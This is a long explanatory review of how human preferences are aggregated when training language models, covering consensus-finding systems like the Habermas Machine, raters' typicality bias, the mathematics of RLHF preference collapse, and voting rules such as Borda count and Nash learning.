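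People in small groups in the UK each wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted from each member's opinion how strongly that member would agree with each candidate, and the system selected the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement.

In over 70% of comparisons, the selected statements won more agreement than statements from a model that was only prompted. Participants also preferred the best of the model's statements to the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, although those members were stating their own views, not seeking agreement. On questions that initially divided a group, at least one of the model's statements won everyone's support 41% of the time.

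The researchers secretly left out some members' opinions to check that the statements reflected the group rather than being agreeable in general. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the included members did on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. Selecting statements for the least satisfied member instead of for the average made no reliable difference.

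A model's statement can include part of a minority view. In one example, two participants thought speed limits were mostly fine, while a third wanted lower limits, partly because fast driving causes pollution. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate but included a proposal to educate people about the pollution caused by fast driving.

#### The Habermas Machine

The team's next system, the Habermas Machine, added voting and a round of criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The system predicts how each group member would rank its candidate statements and finds the winner of this simulated election. Members then rank several such winners, criticise the top one in writing and vote again on revised versions.

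In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who received training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer on average (126 words compared with 105), but participants still agreed with them more than with the mediators' statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how the system compares with professionals.

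Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. But members' own views moved toward the majority more often than away from it. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority grew 20% to 26% of the time.

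Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The same team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 UK residents.

#### Objections to optimising for consensus

An average weight of 0.36 does not protect the minority in any particular group, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The Habermas Machine counts votes by the Schulze method, which can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. In their hypothetical example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins.

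Chooi and colleagues propose giving each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. Under their rule, 30% of the voters could block a statement if they all ranked the same 70% of the alternatives above it. A minority of that size could block the insult, since its members prefer the other 99 statements. In tests with simulated voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard.

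The fairness of the simulated election also depends on how accurately votes are predicted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

General-purpose models that summarise public opinion show a small bias against minorities too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including in a study of two questions with 1,000 opinions each. The summaries represented people less well when those people believed they held a minority view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and roughly 0.02 for one about how AI changes life. The scores came from another model, which was trained on human ratings but agreed only moderately with people's own judgements.

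Other critics object to consensus as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

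### When the middle suits nobody

The case for the typical answer is weakest when people want different things and have little in common. Suppose that 6, 10 and 17 are not guesses but the lengths, in kilometres, of the walks that three friends would like to take. There is no true value around which errors could cancel. For any proposed length x, the algebra behind the diversity prediction theorem gives

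average of (gᵢ − x)² = (m − x)² + variance

By this measure the best single choice is the mean, 11 kilometres, but it still leaves an average squared distance of 20.67 from what the friends want. This is the variance, which the theorem subtracts from the error of a crowd of guessers, but here it measures the dissatisfaction that no single choice can remove.

When users split into two groups that prefer very different lengths, an answer of average length can be the worst choice. Suppose half of users want about 50 words, half want about 450, and each will accept anything within 100 words of their ideal. A 250-word answer matches the average preference but satisfies nobody, while an answer of 50 or 450 words satisfies half of them.

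Giving two answers instead of one would satisfy everyone. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that applies this idea to group statements. A language model writes several statements, each intended for an equal share of the group, so people with opposing views don't have to accept the same one.

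## The view that raters reward what is familiar

Raters may also favour a conventional answer because it feels familiar, even when it is no better than a less common one. This tendency is called typicality bias. The argument for this bias starts with decades of psychological research in which people often liked typical faces, objects and music best.

### The appeal of averages

In 1878, Galton blended photographs of faces into composite portraits. Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, used computers to average digitised photographs of men and women, then had adults rate the attractiveness of the composites and the original faces. Across three samples of men and three of women, the composites scored higher than almost all the individual faces. They were also rated more attractive as more faces went into the blend.

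Blending also makes a face more symmetrical, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the result. Rhodes, Sumich and Byatt (1999), in *Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?*, found that averageness still affected attractiveness when every image was perfectly symmetrical.

Halberstadt and Rhodes (2000), in *The Attractiveness of Nonface Averages*, found a strong relationship between averageness and attractiveness for dogs, birds and wristwatches. In *It's not just average faces that are attractive* (2003), they digitally altered images of birds, fish and cars to make them more or less average, and again the more average versions were more attractive. Some researchers proposed that people prefer average faces because average features signal health and so a good mate, but that would not explain why people prefer average wristwatches.

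Halberstadt and Rhodes also tested whether people liked average examples only because they seemed familiar. Familiarity did not explain the preference for average dogs or birds, but it might explain the preference for average watches. People may therefore like typical examples partly for reasons other than familiarity.

*How to quantify individuality in music performance?* (Wöllner, 2013) describes a 1997 study in which Bruno Repp averaged the timing of several pianists' performances and kept loudness, pitch and tone the same. Experienced listeners ranked the averaged version above the individual performances for quality but below them for individuality. If raters of language models respond as Repp's listeners did, they will choose the more conventional answer as better, and their choices won't show that they find it less individual.

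Averaging does not always improve perceived quality. Wöllner and colleagues recorded the movements of 12 orchestral conductors and averaged them. People tapped along more accurately to the averaged gestures and found them more conventional, but they did not rate their quality significantly higher, and they found the individual conductors more expressive.

### Mere exposure and processing fluency

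Two related ideas from psychology could explain these preferences. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if the encounters brought no benefit. Processing fluency is the ease with which people perceive and understand something. Fluency increases with repetition, clear presentation, longer viewing and how typical something is of its category.

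Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that aesthetic pleasure comes from fluency, the ease with which people process something. On this view, easy processing feels good because it signals successful recognition. It also suggests that people have met the thing before, and things they have met before without harm are usually safe.

In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (2006), Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues tested the explanation on dot patterns, which have nothing to do with choosing a mate. They generated two random patterns as prototypes and moved the dots by varying amounts to create distorted versions. Sixty-eight students first learned to recognise the two families of patterns, then rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns and sorted them into families as fast as they could. Sorting speed was the measure of fluency.

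The students sorted patterns faster, and found them more attractive, the closer they were to a prototype. The correlation between distortion and attractiveness was −0.37. When the researchers controlled for sorting speed, it shrank to −0.20, so fluency accounted for part of the preference. In a second experiment, with distorted squares and diamonds, the correlation shrank from −0.80 to −0.62. Both experiments measured fluency without manipulating it, so some other property of the patterns might have made them easier to sort and more attractive.

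A third experiment addressed this by varying what people had seen beforehand. Twenty-one students viewed 15 distortions of a prototype and then saw the prototype for the first time. They liked it more than a prototype whose distortions they had not seen, and electrodes on their cheeks recorded more activity in the muscle used for smiling. Seeing a particular pattern once before had no reliable effect on liking. If the same mechanism operates in people who rate text, their preferences probably depend on years of reading similar sentences rather than on having seen a particular answer before.

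### When people prefer something less typical

People find some face shapes more attractive than the average one. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa, in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness* (1994), had people rate the attractiveness of 60 women's faces, then averaged the shapes of all 60 and of the 15 rated highest. People preferred the average of the 15, and liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the overall average.

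Exaggerating a face's features does not generally make it more attractive. *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (Rhodes and Tremewan, 1996) found that caricatures were not attractive. The two results are compatible if exaggeration emphasises the oddities of an ordinary face but the attractive features of a blend of attractive faces.

In *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness*, DeBruine, Jones and colleagues (2007) ran five experiments to separate averageness from attractiveness. Some used visual adaptation, in which looking at altered faces for a while shifts a person's sense of what a normal face looks like. Judgements of attractiveness followed a very different pattern from judgements of normality, although the two should have shifted in the same way if attractiveness were simply closeness to the average. DeBruine and colleagues concluded that certain non-average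 features are especially attractive. According to *A Statistical Model of Facial Attractiveness*, averageness and how masculine or feminine a face looks together explain relatively little of the variation in attractiveness, particularly among men.

Research on music also challenges the idea that more typical is always better. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking follows an inverted U, rising with complexity up to a point and then falling. A completely predictable tune is dull and a completely unpredictable one is confusing, so people should like something in between.

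Gold, Pearce and colleagues, in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, tested this with a measure much like the one researchers use for the typicality of text. They trained a statistical model on about 900 folk songs and chorale melodies, then used it to calculate the probability of each note in 55 short melodies. The negative logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the note is. Forty-three listeners rated how much they liked each melody, and they liked melodies of intermediate surprise most. A second study with 27 new listeners gave the same result. Hearing the melodies seven times made people like them less overall, but they still preferred intermediate surprise.

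Earlier evidence for the inverted U was mixed. Gold and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which only 15 found it, while many others found that people preferred typical or familiar music. They attribute the mixed results to inconsistent measures of complexity. Some experiments may also have covered only one side of the curve. If all the melodies in a study range from moderately to extremely surprising, liking falls steadily with surprise, and it looks as if people just prefer predictable melodies.

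### From faces and melodies to text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues applied this psychology to language models in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They propose that raters systematically favour conventional text because of the mere-exposure effect and processing fluency. They also cite schema congruity theory, which predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits their expectations.

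In a 1989 study of schema congruity that *Verbalized Sampling* cites, Meyers-Levy and Tybout found that people rated products that differed moderately from their category more highly than products that matched it completely or differed from it radically.

The research on averages applies only loosely to text. Faces and piano timings consist of quantities that a computer can average, and the result can be a face or performance nobody has encountered before. A computer can't average recommending a cat and recommending fish in this way. For short answers like these, "typical" can only mean common or probable. The case for typicality bias in text therefore rests more on fluency than on the experiments with blended faces.

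Fluency seems relevant to how people judge writing, since the lay raters in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's research mostly gave reasons related to fluency. But being easy to read also makes most answers better. A rater who prefers the clearer of two explanations of a tax form is judging quality, so a preference for conventional text is a bias only if it is stronger than these benefits justify.

The bias probably also varies with the task. Winkielman and colleagues note that people may rely less on fluency when they have other useful information. A rater can test whether a computer program works, but has no comparable check for a joke or a poem.

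Raters also usually judge an answer once, while users may see the same joke or story plot many times. In the study by Gold and colleagues, listeners liked melodies less after repeated hearings. A model trained on an accurate record of people's first impressions could therefore still give answers that they tire of.

### How the bias narrows a model's answers

*Verbalized Sampling* represents the bias as an extra term in the reward. If q(x, y) is the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and p₀ is the reference model, the reward is

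r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

The number α measures how strongly raters favour typical text, and α = 0 means no bias. The probability p₀(y | x) stands in for typicality because a model trained to predict large amounts of text gives higher probabilities to conventional wording. The last term, ε(x), is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally.

To find out what training does with this reward, Zhang, Yu and colleagues substitute it into the exact solution of the RLHF objective, p = p₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. The typicality term contributes a factor of

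exp((α/β) · log p₀) = p₀^(α/β)

Multiplying this by the p₀ already in the solution gives p₀ to the power 1 + α/β. The noise multiplies every answer's weight by the same amount, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The result is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ · exp(q(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Without bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of common answers and reduces the share of rare ones. The effect grows as the bias gets stronger or the KL penalty gets weaker.

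Suppose a model generates three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before preference training. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.5² = 0.25, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.38, gives the new shares. For γ = 5, the same calculation uses fifth powers.

| Exponent | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective answers, from collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
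| γ = 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| γ = 2 (α = β) | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.0 |
| γ = 5 (α = 4β) | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.2 |

The third joke is as good as the first, but at γ = 5 the model produces it about once for every 98 times it produces the first. Zhang, Yu and colleagues try to make such answers more likely with verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities.

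#### Why typicality acts as a tiebreaker

Even a slight bias in raters' choices can have this effect. Let β = 0.1 and α = 0.4, which gives γ = 5. The first joke is 2.5 times as probable as the third under the reference model, so its extra reward for typicality is 0.4 × log 2.5, or about 0.37. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then prefer the first joke to the third only 59% of the time. Training would still make the first joke about 98 times as probable as the third, because dividing the reward by β multiplies the difference in reward by ten.

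Now suppose that the third joke is clearly funnier, with a quality score 1 point higher than the first. Without typicality bias, raters would choose it 73% of the time. The bias reduces the difference in reward from 1 to 0.63, but the trained model still tells the third joke more than 200 times as often as the first. Typicality therefore matters most when answers are about equally good, which is common for jokes, stories and open-ended advice but rare for arithmetic, where a wrong answer is much worse than a right one.

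#### Why a better reward model would not help

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the bias could narrow a model's answers even if the reward model predicted raters' choices exactly and optimisation were perfect. If raters choose the more typical of two equally good jokes 59% of the time, an accurate reward model must score that joke higher. Collecting more choices from the same raters would only make the estimate of their bias more precise. A reward model that measured true quality would avoid the problem, but developers have no record of quality apart from those choices.

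The same difficulty applies to α, which measures bias only if q includes everything that makes an answer good. If conventional answers are also clearer or safer, and q omits those advantages, some of the apparent bias is a preference for better answers.

#### Assumptions behind the formula

The derivation uses the same model to measure typicality and to set the KL penalty. In practice, researchers usually measure typicality with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, while the penalty typically refers to a model that has also gone through supervised fine-tuning. If b(y | x) is the base model's probability, the solution becomes

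p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · b(y | x)^(α/β) · exp(q(x, y)/β)

Training then shifts the model towards answers that have a high probability under the base model. This narrows the model's range if it already tends to give those answers, but could initially widen it if it tends to give different ones.

Answer length causes a larger problem. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose two equally good answers of 100 tokens differ in log-probability by an average of 0.5 per token. The total difference is 50, so with α = 0.4 the more typical answer would get 20 points of extra reward. This implies that raters would choose it practically every time, which is hard to believe.

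An average per token is more plausible, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues use one to estimate α at between 0.46 and 0.65. But with an average, the exponent for answers of n tokens becomes 1 + α/(βn). For α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 5 for a one-token answer and only 1.04 for a 100-token answer. If the three coffee jokes were each 100 tokens long, their shares would change by less than one percentage point.

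The formula also assumes that more typical text always earns more reward. Gold and colleagues found that liking for melodies follows an inverted U, with a peak at moderate surprise. If raters' liking for text does the same, training could still narrow the range of answers, but it would favour moderately surprising ones. If the peak were near the second coffee joke, that joke would become more likely relative to both the most common joke and the rarest.

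## The view that combining raters' votes erases minorities

On this view, minority preferences can disappear when training merges the raters' choices into one score, even if every rater judges soundly and has no bias towards the familiar. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a voting rule, and that training therefore inherits the known failures of voting rules, including the loss of rare but important preferences.

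### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split exactly, with a score difference of log 1.5, or about 0.41. At this stage the minority's share is preserved, because anyone can recover the 60/40 split from the two scores.

The loss occurs when developers train the language model on those scores. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the odds of A against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the resulting share of A for three reference models.

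| KL penalty strength | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 80% | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

Training reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1 and the reference model is neutral. With β = 0.1, a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers. But if the reference model strongly favours B, the minority's choice, and the penalty is strong, the trained model still gives B most of the time.

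Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly, because the trained model inherits the reference model's imbalance. To measure this imbalance, they sampled two answers to each prompt from small open models. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer texts usually have much lower probabilities.

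#### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose a different target, in which an answer's probability depends only on its score:

p*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(r) over all answers. For A and B, the target is a 60/40 split regardless of the reference model. To reach it, they replace the KL penalty with −log p, so training maximises the average of r − log p. The average of −log p is the entropy of the model's answers, so the new term rewards variety.

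Since r = log p* + log Z, the objective equals log Z − KL(p ‖ p*), which is largest when p = p*. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other term of this kind works, apart from additions that leave the optimum unchanged.

The method produced unnatural text when applied directly. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, was above 2,300 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model has not learned to score them. The KL penalty had kept the model close to ordinary language. The researchers therefore used the entropy term only for answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

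The revised method brought the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers closer to the reward model's preferences. The divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama figures come from the setting in which standard RLHF did worst. In the setting where it did best, the divergence fell from 1.53 to 1.33.

These results show a closer match to a reward model, but not a closer match to people or more variety. In the same comparisons, the new models' answers had lower entropy and were more than twice as long. Matching also applies to individual texts rather than ideas, so if A has three equally good wordings and B has one, A's total share rises from 60% to 82%. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Otherwise, a mistake that 40% of raters prefer would appear in 40% of answers.

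### How a third answer changes the winner

With three or more answers, fitting the scores can itself distort raters' preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that influences raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

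Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one score slightly cannot reduce the loss, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. The predicted average rises with the score, so the answer with the higher actual average must have the higher score.

Suppose raters compare three answers that recommend a cat, a fish and a hamster as a pet. Sixty percent rank the cat first, the fish second and the hamster last. The other 40% are allergic to cats and rank the fish first, the hamster second and the cat last.

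| Answer | Against cat | Against fish | Against hamster | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fish | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Hamster | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fish answer has the highest Bradley–Terry score, although most raters prefer the cat answer to it. Its score is about 0.31 above the cat answer's, which implies that 58% of raters would choose fish over a cat, but only 40% would. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the trained model would recommend fish about 95% of the time. If developers remove the hamster answer, which no rater ranks first, the cat answer scores highest.

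Fish is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability more than strong support from part of the population. Critics object that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. If so, raters with varied tastes could still produce a model that gives conventional answers.

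#### Duplicates, strategy and strength of feeling

The number of similar answers in the comparison matters too. Suppose the candidate set contains four wordings of the cat answer, and raters split evenly between them. Each cat answer now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and fish wins 52%, so the cat moves back into first place even though raters' tastes haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce such near-duplicates because they concentrate probability on a few kinds of answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives answers less weight when many similar ones are present, but someone must still decide which answers count as similar. Weighting also can't help a minority whose preferred answer is missing from the candidate set.

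Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the rule can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like cats pretend to prefer a hamster to fish, the average win rate of fish falls to 40% and the cat answer wins.

The Borda count also largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their feedback slightly improves the advice for most users but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Giving more weight to intense preferences would help here, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

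Siththaranjan and colleagues used real preference data to test how merging different judgements changes a reward model. In the dataset, from Anthropic, raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness judgements and 25% for one trained on both. The raters had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much merging would erase disagreement about taste. As a remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer.

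According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often discard the disagreement even earlier, by collecting several votes on a pair of answers and keeping only the majority's choice. Fitting scores to these labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The cat answer wins both of its contests, and the data don't show that 40% of raters ranked it last.

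### What the impossibility results prove

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a model trained on a single reward cannot serve every group well when groups want different things. They compare this shared model with one trained only on a given group's preferences, and show that the group's loss from using the shared model has a minimum proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the raters. This minimum is therefore highest for small groups with unusual preferences.

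The proof assumes a fixed set of distinct groups and rewards that are linear functions of an answer's features. If two groups want opposite answers, no shared model can be the best one for both, however developers combine the votes. So the theorem doesn't show that RLHF strikes a worse compromise than other methods would.

In the accompanying experiment, a reward model became much less accurate for one group of raters when the other group greatly outnumbered it. GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second group's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 72% for the first and fell to 42% for the second, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

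#### The cost to the average user

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training on comparisons at least makes users satisfied on average. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number s, which they call β, sets how reliably choices follow those values. A user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time if s = 1 and 99% of the time if s = 5.

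Distortion is the highest average value that any model could achieve, divided by the average value that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of what was possible. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 5, this is about 2.5. This is because comparisons hide how much people care. Suppose that 20% of users value answer X at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With s = 5, X wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, like every other answer, so nobody could identify it from the votes, even though its average value is 0.2 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

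Without a KL penalty, RLHF has a distortion of at most D(s)², or about 6.4 for s = 5. For large s, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. When the model must stay close to a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. But the proof uses comparisons dominated by an answer that the reference model almost never gives. Developers usually draw the answers for comparison from the reference model or a similar one, and Gölz and colleagues leave that case open.

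A reward model can also fail to reflect raters' preferences for reasons unrelated to the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this by Ge and others for reward models that compute scores as a linear function of fixed features. Even when every rater prefers answer A to answer B, such a model can rank A below B, because the same few parameters also have to fit all the other comparisons.

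### Other ways to count the votes

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the language model for the worst-off group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the reward models and repeating. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. In a test with the same two simulated groups, GPT-4 chose the resulting model's answers over the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained on a single reward, with one group outnumbering the other 10 to 1, scored 55% and 45%. These figures are rough because the test used only 50 prompts.

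This approach can give a tiny group a lot of influence. If 99% of users want A, 1% want B, and each group values the other answer at zero, the worst-off group does best when the model gives A and B equally often. Only half of all users then get what they want.

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use a single score. It trains a language model towards a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. It does this by having the model compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is D(s), the lowest that any method can guarantee, even when the model must stay close to a reference model.

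Nash learning does little for minorities. Its target, the maximal lottery, gives all the probability to any answer that beats every other by majority vote, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. A KL penalty softens this outcome but doesn't change the target. The lottery spreads probability over several answers only when majorities form a cycle. For example, one third of people might rank cats first, then fish, then hamsters; another third fish, then hamsters, then cats; and the last third hamsters, then cats, then fish. Two thirds then prefer cats to fish, two thirds prefer fish to hamsters, and two thirds prefer hamsters to cats, so the lottery gives each answer a third of the probability.

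*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a model with groups in proportion to their share of the population. The simplest proportional rule, random dictatorship, picks one rater at random and returns that rater's favourite answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of one under which no rater gains by lying about their preferences.

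The table compares what these rules would do without a KL penalty. For the worst-off-group rule, it assumes that people value their first choice at 1, a middle choice at one half and their last at 0.

| Rule | A and B, split 60/40 | Cat, fish and hamster | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard RLHF) | A always | Fish always | A result that doesn't depend on which other answers raters saw |
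| Copeland (majority labels) | A always | Cat always | Any record of how large the minority was |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | A always | Cat always | Minority answers, unless majorities form a cycle |
| Random dictatorship | A 60%, B 40% | Cat 60%, fish 40% | Compromises that are many people's second choice |
| Worst-off group | A 50%, B 50% | Cat 33%, fish 67% | Average satisfaction, and it needs to know the groups |

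Every rule in the table has at least one drawback, and Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can have all the properties people would want. *Differential Voting* (2026) therefore treats the rule as a design choice and constructs training losses that implement different rules. Most of this work is still theoretical, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between these training methods and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

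### Does an assistant need one default?

Developers could reply that an assistant has to give some answer, and that the majority's answer is the best guess when the assistant has no information about the user. A single default is also easier to test, and it treats all users alike.

This defence depends on how well the raters represent users. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its raters for InstructGPT partly for their agreement with researchers' judgements. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. A majority among such raters may be a minority among users, and selecting for agreement excludes some dissenters before voting begins.

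The defence also depends on the assumption that each user gets one answer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers models that offer k answers and let the user choose. Such a model can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any rival that gives one answer, which is 75% for three answers. Drawing several answers from a model trained by Nash learning doesn't guarantee this win rate, because the model may give the same answer every time, such as always recommending a cat.

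Assistants often also know something about their users from account settings or earlier conversations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) that Nash learning is optimal only if everyone gets the same distribution of answers. Their method learns from one comparison per user but lets the distribution depend on which groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or remote workers. It guarantees every group the distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole.

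They tested their method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The new method again did best, at 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. This time, giving all the answers equally often did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the six were false.

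## The view that raters were never shown the alternatives

Unlike the explanations so far, this one doesn't assume that raters had different kinds of answers to choose from. Language models usually write all the candidates, and if those resemble one another, a rater who wants something else can't express that preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this lack of variety keeps standard training methods from learning preferences that many people hold.

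Their example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one, perhaps a reminder that healing takes time. If a model nearly always writes secular replies, a religious rater chooses between two secular replies and picks the warmer or shorter one. The recorded choice looks the same as one made by a rater who wanted secular comfort.

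Suppose that 5% of a model's replies mention faith. The chance that a set of k independent replies includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is only 19% for a set of four. A developer would need 45 replies to reach 90%, and no rater will read 45 replies to one prompt.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between two secular replies gives no direct information about how either would fare against a religious one. The few sets that contain both kinds provide that information, so a large enough dataset could in principle reveal the preference. However, those comparisons may be too rare to affect training much. The previous section described a milder form of this problem, in which the Borda count depends on which options raters see.

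### What people choose and what models offer

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 adults through the polling company YouGov to find out what people choose when they have alternatives. They surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, chose the answer they preferred from four short answers.

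One of the four answers was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers had asked only to be brief. They had the same model write answers reflecting different values and picked three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

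The researchers scored each choice as 0 for a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced answer and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer. They averaged each participant's scores on each dimension, leaving out prompts where the participant chose the default. In all five countries, scores centred on the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four combinations of values. The countries differed little. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday requests, whereas World Values Survey questions are about God, abortion and national pride.

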